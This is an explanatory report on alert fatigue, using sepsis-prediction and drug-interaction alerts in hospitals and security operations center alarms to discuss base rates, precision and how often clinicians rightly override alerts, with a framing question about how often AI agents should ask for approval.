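# Alert fatigue in clinical decision support and security operations, and what it implies for how often AI agents should ask for approval

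## What alert fatigue is, and why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's attention or response to automated warnings after they have seen many warnings, or many uninformative ones. The term is most common in writing about hospitals, where software checks doctors' orders and warns of possible errors. Network security teams have the same problem with alarms from their monitoring software. People can also tire of requests from AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a person's behalf. Some agents ask the person to allow or deny an action before taking it.

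An alert is an automated message that something may be wrong and that a person should check it or make a decision. Suppose a doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient who already takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The ordering software finds the pair in its table of known interactions and opens a window warning of a higher risk of bleeding. The doctor must cancel the order, change it or click past the warning before she can continue. This is called an interruptive alert, while a passive alert, such as an icon beside the drug's name, would let her keep working. If she places the order unchanged, she overrides the alert. She may have a good reason, since the patient may have taken both drugs together before without harm, or the ward may already be testing his blood every day.

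Federal policy helped spread such warnings through American hospitals. A 2009 law rewarded hospitals and practices for adopting electronic records, according to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. One later condition was turning on checks for drug-drug and drug-allergy interactions. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of non-federal acute care hospitals with a certified record system rose from 59% to 97%. The review found moderately strong evidence that software of this kind reduces medication errors, and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs.

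The other example comes from a security operations center, the team that monitors an organization's networks. An analyst starts her shift with a queue of alarms. Overnight, monitoring software has flagged anything in the logs that matched a rule or looked unusual, such as a login from a country where the company has no office, or a laptop sending out far more data than usual. She opens the login alarm, finds that the employee is traveling, closes it and moves to the next one. Reviewing these alarms is her job, whereas the drug warning interrupted the doctor's other work. Siva Kumar (2015), in *Suppressing false alerts in data security*, described false alerts inundating on-call engineers as a situation familiar to people in the field.

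### Four quantities, with one hospital's figures

An alert's usefulness depends on how often it points to a real danger. A study of a sepsis warning system provides the figures needed to calculate this. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and prompt treatment lowers the risk of death. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, built a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared those scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. They counted a hospitalization as alerted if the score ever reached 6. Their published counts, with some subtraction, give the number of alerted and unalerted hospitalizations with and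 without sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the danger is present, here 2,552 of 38,455, or 6.6%. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers for which the system raises an alert, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases in which the system stays silent, here 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the system raises an alert, here the remaining 17%.

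Precision, which medical papers usually call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that point to a real danger. At Michigan it was 843 of 6,971, or 12%. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, the share of real dangers that trigger an alert, because true alerts are the numerator of both. Sensitivity matters to a patient with sepsis, who needs the system to detect it, while a clinician who has only the alert to go on needs precision to judge how likely the danger is to be real.

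Precision can still overstate how useful an alert is, because the clinician may already know about the danger when an alert is true. Only 183 of the Michigan patients with sepsis both set off an alert and had not received timely antibiotics, which is one in 38 of the 6,971 hospitalizations with alerts.

### Overrides, and the loose definition of fatigue

The fact that clinicians override most of the medication alerts they see proves little about fatigue, though people often cite it as proof. In the Michigan table, a clinician who acted on every true alert and dismissed every false one would have overridden 88% of the alerts. A clinician who dismissed 88% at random, without reading any, would have had the same override rate but missed about 740 patients with sepsis. Someone has to review the cases to tell the two clinicians apart. An override is appropriate if expert reviewers judge that it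 was the right decision, and overriding a false alert generally is.

Research on alert fatigue mostly lacks explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present. For *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues searched three databases up to 2024 for the definitions researchers use, and found 22 systematic reviews that reported at least one figure about alerts to clinicians. One of the 22 gave such criteria, known as an operational definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Twelve reviews reported how many alerts fired, ten reported override rates, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

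Other attempts to define the term have been no more successful. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a scoping review from 2025, aimed at a single definition, but many of the publications it covered defined the term loosely or not at all. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, from 2026, treats fatigue as high override rates together with a shift from deliberate thinking to rules of thumb. A hospital where very attentive doctors override many poor alerts would meet the first half of that definition.

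Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences on how people respond. Dismissing a false alert counts as an appropriate response, so the perfect clinician at Michigan would score 100% despite her override rate. The requirement that the fall be sustained is meant to exclude temporary drops, such as during a month when staff are short or the wards are full.

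The proposal requires expert review of individual responses, which is slow, and a baseline from before the fatigue set in. A hospital that starts measuring years after it turned its alerts on may find results that are already low and steady, and so miss the earlier decline. Ray and colleagues call their proposal hypothetical and say it still needs empirical testing.

They want a stricter measure because the wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong fix. They discuss an outpatient study in which override rates differed widely between types of alert. Warnings about drug interactions had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. They reason that tired people would dismiss all types at about the same rate, so this pattern points to misjudgment or to badly designed interaction warnings. If so, showing the severity of an interaction more clearly would help,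 while cutting the number of warnings could let dangerous drug combinations through. This inference is uncertain, because people might also tire of just one type of alert if that type is usually wrong.

### How the base rate sets precision

The 12% at Michigan follows from the other three quantities. Take any number of cases, N. The danger is present in N × base rate of them, and the system raises an alert in a share of those equal to its sensitivity. That gives the true alerts. The danger is absent in N × (1 − base rate) cases, and the system raises an alert in a share of those equal to one minus its specificity. That gives the false alerts. Precision is the true alerts divided by all alerts, and N cancels:

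precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given a danger into the probability of a danger given an alert. With the Michigan figures, true alerts make up 0.066 × 0.33, or about 0.022, of all cases, and false alerts make up 0.934 × 0.17, or about 0.159. The two add up to 0.181, and dividing 0.022 by 0.181 gives 12%, which matches the reported precision.

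A rearrangement makes the role of each quantity plainer:

true alerts per false alert = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate]

Most alerts are true only if this number exceeds one. When a danger is rare, the first bracket is roughly equal to the base rate, so the false-alarm rate must be smaller than the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity. At Michigan, even a sepsis model that caught every case would have needed a false-alarm rate below about 7%. The actual model had a sensitivity of 33%, which lowered the limit to a little over 2%, but its false-alarm rate was 17%.

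Epic's original model also performed unevenly in tests elsewhere. Researchers often grade such models by the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Michigan figure was 0.63, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the original that ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. In 2022 Epic released a better model, version 2, which uses a different statistical method and which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

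In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same scale and beat the original at every site. To compare precision, they set the threshold at each site to give 60% sensitivity. The table shows the precision they reported alongside the precision the formula gives from their rounded figures.

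| Health system | Base rate | Specificity | Precision by formula | Precision reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 25% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 27% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 22% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity of the four, with a false-alarm rate a third of Oregon's. Its precision was still lower than Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. The last two columns differ slightly because of rounding. When the false-alarm rate is only a few percent, half a percentage point is enough to change precision noticeably.

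These figures treat a whole hospital stay as one case. A clinician who receives an alert may want to know whether the patient will develop sepsis within hours, and the base rate for a four-hour window is far lower than for a stay. Over four hours, precision fell to between 2% and 4%, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each one followed by sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an equivalent figure of 109 patients for the original model at Michigan.

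When Vaidya covered a later meta-analysis for a health-technology outlet, a company spokesperson said that it drew largely on studies of first-generation models and pointed to the validation at four health systems. That is a fair defense of the model's ability to rank patients, but the precision of 13% to 26% comes from the same validation, and all four sites had tuned the model beforehand. The sensitivity of 60% is also inflated, because the test left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, for whom the model gives no reliable score. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, where the sensitivity would be closer to 42% if they were counted as misses.

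### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Sepsis is common compared with intrusions into computer networks. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* presented the arithmetic to designers of security software. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the danger is. The paper's opening example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having the disease.

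He then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, which writes 1,000,000 audit records a day. There are two attempted intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is about 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. The table follows his calculation, but the middle row and the lower right figure are additions, calculated with the same formula.

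| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the system detects every intrusion | Precision if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

A large improvement in sensitivity raises precision only modestly across each row of the table. Precision falls sharply down each column as the false-alarm rate rises, and even a specificity of 99.9% leaves 98 of every 100 alerts false here. The rearranged formula shows why. Raising sensitivity from 70% to its maximum of 100% multiplies the ratio of true to false alerts by only about 1.4. The false-alarm rate can keep falling, and each tenfold cut multiplies the ratio by ten. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector's performance.

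He compared this standard with published tests of detectors, several of which had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allows. Systems that flag anything unusual did worst. Some systems that look for known attack signatures came close to the required level, though he doubted how well those results would carry over to real networks. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

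Axelsson had less evidence for the part of his argument that concerns people. He assumed a single security officer with other duties, and believed the officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if about half were false, even when there were few enough to investigate every one. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. The base rate was his own estimate, and the model treats all intrusions as one kind of event. An intruder who uses a stolen account for weeks would leave far more than ten records and would be easier to find than the table implies. A busier attacker or a quieter network would change every figure in the table. The order of magnitude is less open to doubt, because the base rate would have to rise enormously before a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 became tolerable.

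### What a higher threshold gains and loses

Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold for an alert. Raising the threshold is the obvious way to reduce false alerts. Part of Epic's defense in 2021, according to Healthcare Innovation, was that the Michigan researchers had invited false positives by setting the threshold low.

Engineers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as a curve, with one point for each possible alert threshold. The curve runs from a threshold so low that the system flags everything, where both rates are 100%, to one so high that it flags nothing, where both are zero. Raising the threshold therefore lowers both rates. It usually improves precision too, because a useful detector stops flagging harmless cases faster than dangerous ones.

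To illustrate the tradeoff with invented but plausible figures, suppose a higher threshold had raised the original sepsis model's specificity at Michigan from 83% to 95% and lowered its sensitivity from 33% to 15%. The number of alerted hospitalizations would have fallen from 6,971 to about 2,180, and precision would have risen from 12% to about 18%. Clinicians would have received about 4,300 fewer false alerts, but the model would have missed about 460 more patients with sepsis, in addition to the 1,709 it already missed. Epic's objection is correct about the false positives, but a higher threshold would have further reduced the model's already low sensitivity.

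Raising the threshold can be a much better trade when the danger is rarer. Suppose a higher threshold moved Axelsson's detector along its curve, from catching every intrusion at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 to catching 70% at 1 in 100,000. The officer would then get between two and three alarms a day instead of about 102, and more than half would be real. But three in ten intrusions would raise no alarm. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an undetected intrusion does and on whether anyone was investigating the hundred or so daily alarms before the change.

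The same threshold can also perform differently from one hospital to another. Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold for version 2 of the sepsis model at 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, on a scale of 0 to 100, to reach 60% sensitivity at both. A hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more cases.

Changing a detector's threshold can reduce missed cases or false alarms, but reducing one increases the other. Reducing both requires a better detector. At a sensitivity of 60%, the original Epic model had a precision of 7% to 14% across the four health systems, and version 2 had 13% to 26%. Precision nearly doubled, but about three in four alerts were still false even at the best site.

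## How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right to

Clinicians override most medication alerts in almost every hospital and clinic with published figures. A 2006 review of 17 papers found override rates between 49% and 96%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found nearly the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%. Software logs every override, so these rates are much easier to collect than expert judgments of whether the clinicians were right.

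Several reviews are limited to drug interaction alerts. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, covers 34 studies lasting from four days to 46 months. Override rates ranged from 55% to 98%. In the largest study, clinicians at ten American sites overrode 91% of 3.1 million alerts.

Two teams have pooled such studies and reached different averages. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combines 16 articles and estimates an average override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that had not yet passed peer review, and estimated 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%). These intervals describe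 uncertainty about the average and are much narrower than the spread between hospitals, which ran from 55.4% to 95.7% in the second analysis.

The 2024 analysis also has an I² of 100%, which means that an estimated practically all of the variation between its studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The pooled average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular hospital will find.

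### Why the rates differ so much

Some of the variation in override rates comes from how researchers count overrides. Villa Zapata and colleagues list two Massachusetts studies that each covered 24,849 interaction alerts at two sites over 36 months, so both teams evidently used the same alerts. One team reported that clinicians overrode 60% of them, and the other reported 55%, the lowest published rate.

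Physicians can also accept an alert and override it later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many physicians who backed out of an order after an alert went on to place it again, so it counts an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A study that records only the first response would count the same alert as accepted.

Hospitals also differ in which alerts they show. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 Massachusetts alerts, a high rate for interaction alerts. Those alerts had already been screened to remove clinically unimportant warnings. Most American hospitals buy their interaction tables from a few vendors, who disagree about which interactions are serious, but Villa Zapata and colleagues found that studies did not report which table was in use.

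Override rates also vary with the setting, the clinician's seniority and how sick the patient is. At one Korean hospital, clinicians overrode 94% of alerts about prohibited drug pairs in the emergency department and 57% on the general wards. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* covers 102,887 alerts in another emergency department. Residents, doctors still in training, overrode 64% of their alerts, and senior faculty overrode 56%. The override rate was 57% for the sickest patients and 69% for the least sick.

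A few published figures are wrong. The 2020 review lists 46.2% for a study that reported 73.3%. Correcting this would barely change the bottom of the review's range, because another study found 46% for one kind of allergy alert. Villa Zapata and colleagues list 24,231 interaction alerts for an intensive care study, but that number was the study's total for five types of alert. Neither error changes the general picture, but differences of a few percentage points between reviews deserve little weight.

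### The reasons clinicians give

Many ordering systems ask for a reason when a clinician overrides an alert, usually from a fixed list. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 different reasons across ten sites, which each offered between three and 100. Some of the reasons had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three categories accounted for 78% of overrides: the clinician would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

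Monitoring was also a common reason for overrides at a Saudi hospital. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), physicians chose "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of overrides and promised to adjust the dose for another 27%. Both are reasonable plans, but the doctor has yet to carry them out, and the software usually neither orders the blood test that monitoring may require nor checks that anyone else has ordered it.

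Clinicians may pick whichever reason closes the alert window fastest. In the intensive care units of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where giving a reason for overriding a drug interaction alert was optional, clinicians gave one for only 28% of the overrides that researchers examined. About two thirds of those reasons were "will monitor."

The same hospital let clinicians choose "inaccurate warning" as a reason for overriding an alert, which should help identify bad alerts. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) reports that clinicians overrode 26,501 alerts in intensive care over five months and chose this reason for 268 of them, or 1%. Only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode an alert used it. Reviewers examined 93 of these overrides and agreed that 61 were appropriate. Some of the alerts were clearly wrong. In one, the software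 matched an allergy to heparin with an order for potassium chloride because both records listed salt water as an ingredient. Clinicians corrected only one of the 48 allergy records involved.

### How reviewers decide that an override was appropriate

Studies of whether overrides were appropriate rely on chart review. Researchers take a sample of overrides and write criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines and the experience of doctors and pharmacists. Two reviewers, often clinical pharmacists, then independently read each patient's record and apply the criteria. A third person settles any disagreement.

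The team that studied "inaccurate warning" counted an allergy alert override as inappropriate if the patient had the recorded allergy, the reaction had involved the immune system, and the patient had not tolerated the drug since. The team made an exception for patients undergoing desensitization, in which doctors give an allergic patient gradually increasing doses of the drug.

Reviewers usually agree with each other. The standard measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies the 2020 review covers. High agreement means reviewers applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be too strict or too lenient.

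The share of overrides judged appropriate can depend heavily on the criteria and sample. In the "inaccurate warning" study, none of the 15 interaction overrides was judged appropriate. A larger study of apparently the same six units, in an overlapping period, found that 82% of interaction overrides were appropriate. The smaller study included only cases in which a clinician had called the warning inaccurate, and it counted an override as inappropriate whenever the interaction put the patient at risk, however rare the harm. Few overrides could count as appropriate by that standard, because the risk an interaction alert describes is usually real but small. The smaller study is the source of the 0% in the 0% to 95% range that the 2020 review gives for appropriate interaction overrides.

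O'Sullivan and colleagues report a similarly wide range, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides being inappropriate. The low figure matches a result in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, an evaluation at a large teaching hospital. Prescribers there overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of those overrides and recommended a change in 3.2%. This standard is more forgiving than written criteria, because a pharmacist may recommend no change when an override is merely tolerable.

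### Which alerts clinicians are right to override

*Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of alerts, between 2009 and 2012, at a 793-bed teaching hospital whose staff had developed its ordering software. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. The rate was 82% for allergies, 68% for interactions and 52% for duplicates.

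The researchers also judged whether clinicians were right to override three other types of alert. These suggested a different drug or dose for patients with weak kidneys, a safer choice for older patients, or a drug from the formulary, the hospital's list of preferred medicines. The table compares their results with those of three other studies, using figures from the 2020 review where it has them. The two intensive care columns cover the same hospital before and after it replaced its own software with a commercial system.

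| Share of overrides that were appropriate | Inpatients, 2009–2012 | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% | 82% | – | – |
| Drug allergy | 96.5% | 92% | 94% | 83% |
| Formulary | 82.5% | 57% | – | – |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 12% | 84% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 26% | 39% | 57% | 14% |
| Kidney function | 2% | 12% | 27% | 87.5% |

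Clinicians were nearly always right to override allergy and duplicate alerts. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) found the same for allergy alerts in a study of more than 150,000 at one health system, where reviewers judged over 96% of overrides appropriate. Allergy lists contain many entries that are out of date or were never allergies, such as nausea after a painkiller. A duplicate alert may appear because the doctor is switching a patient from one drug to a similar one, or needs two tablet strengths to make up a dose.

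The share of kidney alert overrides that were appropriate varies widely. It was only 2% at Nanji's hospital, and *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports 29% for outpatients. In intensive care, it rose from 27% to 87.5% after the change of software. Staff had made the kidney alerts in the old system as specific as they could. The commercial system added warnings about potassium, magnesium and other salts, which doctors in intensive care routinely give to correct low levels in the blood. These warnings made up half of the kidney overrides that reviewers examined, and almost all were safe to dismiss.

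After another installation of commercial software, clinicians overrode every kidney alert for a year, according to *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides* (Shah, Amato and Garlo, 2021). EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* reported that reviewers approved 90.5% of overrides for one kind of kidney alert and 76.5% for another. Knowing that an alert concerns the kidneys therefore gives little idea of whether a doctor should follow it.

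Interaction alerts vary for related reasons. In the evaluation of "very severe" interactions, one combination of two blood thinners accounted for half of all alerts. Doctors often stop one blood thinner as they start another, and software that checks too long a period treats the two orders as overlapping. The 12% for outpatients is harder to explain. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care over the same three years, and its reviewers judged 68% of interaction overrides appropriate. The two studies may have used different criteria or sampled different interactions.

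Nanji and colleagues concluded that about 60% of the overrides they reviewed were appropriate. That figure may not describe the whole hospital, although people often quote it as if it did. The six rates in the first column have a simple average of 61%, which suggests that the reviewers examined roughly equal numbers of each alert type, but the hospital's clinicians did not see equal numbers. Nanji and colleagues report that clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts over the three years, and only 25,616 of those overrides involved interactions. If we assume that the total includes only interaction, allergy and duplicate alerts, the three types covered by the 73.3% figure, then about 94% of the overrides were appropriate. The 60% figure could therefore be far from what a doctor at the hospital experienced.

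Much of this evidence also comes from one place. At least 14 of the 23 studies in the 2020 review share a co-author, Diane Seger, whose group works with Boston hospitals. Shared methods make the studies easier to compare, but any peculiarity in the group's criteria or the hospitals' software would recur across the literature.

### Whether patients come to harm

Five of the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* counted adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine) after overrides, and all five found more when the override was inappropriate. A study of dose alerts in intensive care found 5.0 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite another comparison, in which the rates were 9.4% for inappropriate overrides and 4.3% for appropriate ones.

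The most detailed study followed patients in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital from July 2016 to April 2017. Clinicians saw 24,231 alerts of five types and overrode 88.5% of them. Researchers selected 2,448 overrides of clinically important warnings and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. They then looked for injuries among patients who had received the drug named in the warning.

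| Alert type | Override rate | Events per 100 appropriate overrides | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Patient's age | 2.3% | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 0 | 30.8 |

The usual summary of this study is 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. These are simple averages of the two right-hand columns, so the 41 dose overrides and the 21 age overrides each count as much as the roughly 1,800 interaction overrides. The interaction row is a better guide to the typical case. A separate analysis that adjusted for patients' age, sex and severity of illness found that the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one (confidence interval 4.6 to 7.7).

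There were only 56 events, and reviewers thought 52 of them might have had another cause. Of the 50 events the researchers classed as serious, 36 were lengthened QT intervals on a heart monitor. The QT interval is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover. Some drugs lengthen it, and a very long interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The researchers counted any interval above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event, whether or not the patient had symptoms.

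This definition may also exaggerate the link between inappropriate overrides and harm, because the criteria for appropriateness included the patient's QT interval before the new drug. If that interval was already long, the override was more likely to be judged inappropriate, and the patient was also more likely to cross 500 milliseconds afterward, with or without the drug. Adjusting for general severity of illness would not fully correct for this.

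One patient with an interval of 535 milliseconds on admission received trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, despite a warning about its interaction with an HIV drug. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers called the override only a possible cause because the patient was also taking another drug that can lengthen the interval.

No observational study of this kind can establish how many injuries clinicians would have prevented by following the alerts. A doctor who cancels one drug must often choose another, which has its own risks. Most inappropriate overrides cause no detectable injury. At the rates in the table, about 89 of every 100 inappropriate interaction overrides led to no event during the hospital stay. Some harm would have appeared only after the patient went home.

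After a doctor wrongly overrides an alert, a pharmacist with more time to consider it could still get the prescription corrected. In the evaluation of "very severe" interactions, prescribers accepted 79% of the changes that pharmacists recommended.

There is little evidence on the net effect. Only five of O'Sullivan and colleagues' 44 studies measured clinical outcomes. AHRQ concluded that the benefits of these systems are hard to compare with the harms because researchers have generally measured them in separate studies and different settings.

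### Whether overrides show that clinicians ignore alerts

A high override rate is commonly taken to mean either that the alerts are poor and clinicians sensibly dismiss them, or that clinicians have stopped paying attention. Appropriateness studies are often cited for the first interpretation because reviewers approve so many overrides. These studies don't rule out the second, because a clinician who reads no alerts can also have a high rate of appropriate overrides if most of the alerts are poor.

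Suppose a clinician sees 100 alerts, 20 of which call for a change to the prescription, and overrides 90. If she picks the 90 at random, she will on average override 72 of the 80 unhelpful alerts and 18 of the 20 useful ones, and reviewers would call 80% of her overrides appropriate. If she instead reads each alert and accepts ten, all of them useful, she overrides the 80 unhelpful alerts and the other ten useful ones, and reviewers would call 89% appropriate. Reading the alerts means that eight more prescriptions get a needed change, but it raises the appropriateness rate by only nine percentage points. Differences in reviewers' criteria can easily change the rate by more than that.

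Comparing override rates for useful and unhelpful alerts is a better test of whether clinicians are paying attention. Researchers rarely make this comparison directly, because they review only the alerts that clinicians overrode. Several indirect comparisons suggest that clinicians do distinguish between useful and unhelpful alerts. Staff in the Boston intensive care units overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that older patients should avoid. Among hospital inpatients, doctors overrode around 80% of allergy alerts in general, but 46% when the patient had a recorded history of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, to the drug. The lower override rate for the sickest emergency patients is also consistent with this.

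Clinicians who override alerts most often can still be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* selected the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates, reviewed eight overrides from each, and found 338 of the 496 appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harms such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or a heart disturbance. In the study of outpatient kidney alerts, the share of overrides that were appropriate was only slightly higher among clinicians who overrode less often than among those who overrode most.

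Other results look more like inattention. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* covers 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. The difference is statistically significant but too small to matter to a patient. Unless nearly all the patients with life-threatening entries had since taken the drug safely, the severity of the recorded reaction had almost no effect on what clinicians did.

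Doctors can also handle an alert correctly for the wrong reason. In a simulation study by van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues (2010), *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts*, doctors mostly handled alerts correctly, but the rules and reasoning they relied on were often wrong. A doctor might dismiss an alert that deserves dismissal because she misunderstands the interaction, and chart reviewers would mark the override as appropriate. The same misunderstanding could later lead her to dismiss a dangerous alert. The researchers also questioned whether "will monitor" was safe to offer as a ready-made reason for overriding an alert.

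The appropriateness data support the first interpretation most strongly for allergy and duplicate alerts, where reviewers approved the great majority of overrides in almost every study. The data also show that clinicians dismiss some warnings they should follow, particularly about kidney function in systems where those warnings are specific, but not why they do so. A clinician may have missed the warning, misjudged it or disagreed with the reviewers' criteria, and only missing it is a failure of attention.

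Clinicians can have a low override rate and still handle alerts badly. MedGuard, an alert system tested on 52,654 outpatient prescriptions, had an override rate of only 39%, but reviewers judged just 2% of those overrides appropriate, which means clinicians wrongly dismissed about 38% of all alerts. In the Boston intensive care units, clinicians overrode 88.5% of alerts but wrongly dismissed only about 16%, if the reviewed overrides were typical. The two sets of reviewers used different criteria, so the exact gap means little. But a hospital comparing override rates alone would conclude that MedGuard's users made fewer mistakes, when the reviews suggest they made more.

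## How security analysts deal with their alert queues

A security analyst has to investigate what somebody else did, often on another company's network, whereas a doctor who sees a drug warning has usually just placed the order that triggered it and knows why. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes an analyst whose customer sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. Attackers sometimes enter such commands into web forms, a technique called SQL injection, so the monitoring software raises an alert when those words appear in network traffic. As a result, the analyst's center gets an alert every time the customer sells one of these tables.

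The alert goes to a system that gathers alerts and logs from many tools, and waits there in a queue until a first-line analyst, known as Tier 1, triages it. She opens the alert, sees that the website received an order for furniture, and closes it. If she suspected a real attack, or lacked the skills to tell, she would escalate it to Tier 2. According to *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), Tier 2 analysts work out which systems an attack has reached, and they can block the activity or deactivate an account. Some centers have a third tier that hunts for threats no alert has revealed.

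A security analyst's whole job is handling alerts, but unlike an interruptive drug warning, a security alert doesn't block her other work, and she can leave it in the queue all day. False alerts take time she could have spent on true ones. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) traces alert fatigue to this shortage of time, combined with detection rules that aim to miss as few threats as possible.

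Employers can push analysts toward either kind of mistake. Some centers judge analysts by the number of cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Outsourced centers, which monitor other companies' networks for a fee, often lack the authority to shut anything down and can only notify the customer. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees said that analysts there report almost anything suspicious because they fear fines or looking incompetent. The customer then has to deal with the false alerts.

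### What "99% false positives" rests on

Alahmadi and colleagues began with an online survey of 20 people who work in security operations centers, which they used to choose interview topics. They claimed no statistical significance for the answers.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| My monitoring tools frequently report events that did not happen | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| My monitoring tools frequently miss events that did happen | 5 | 9 | 6 |
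| Most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts | 12 | 4 | 4 |
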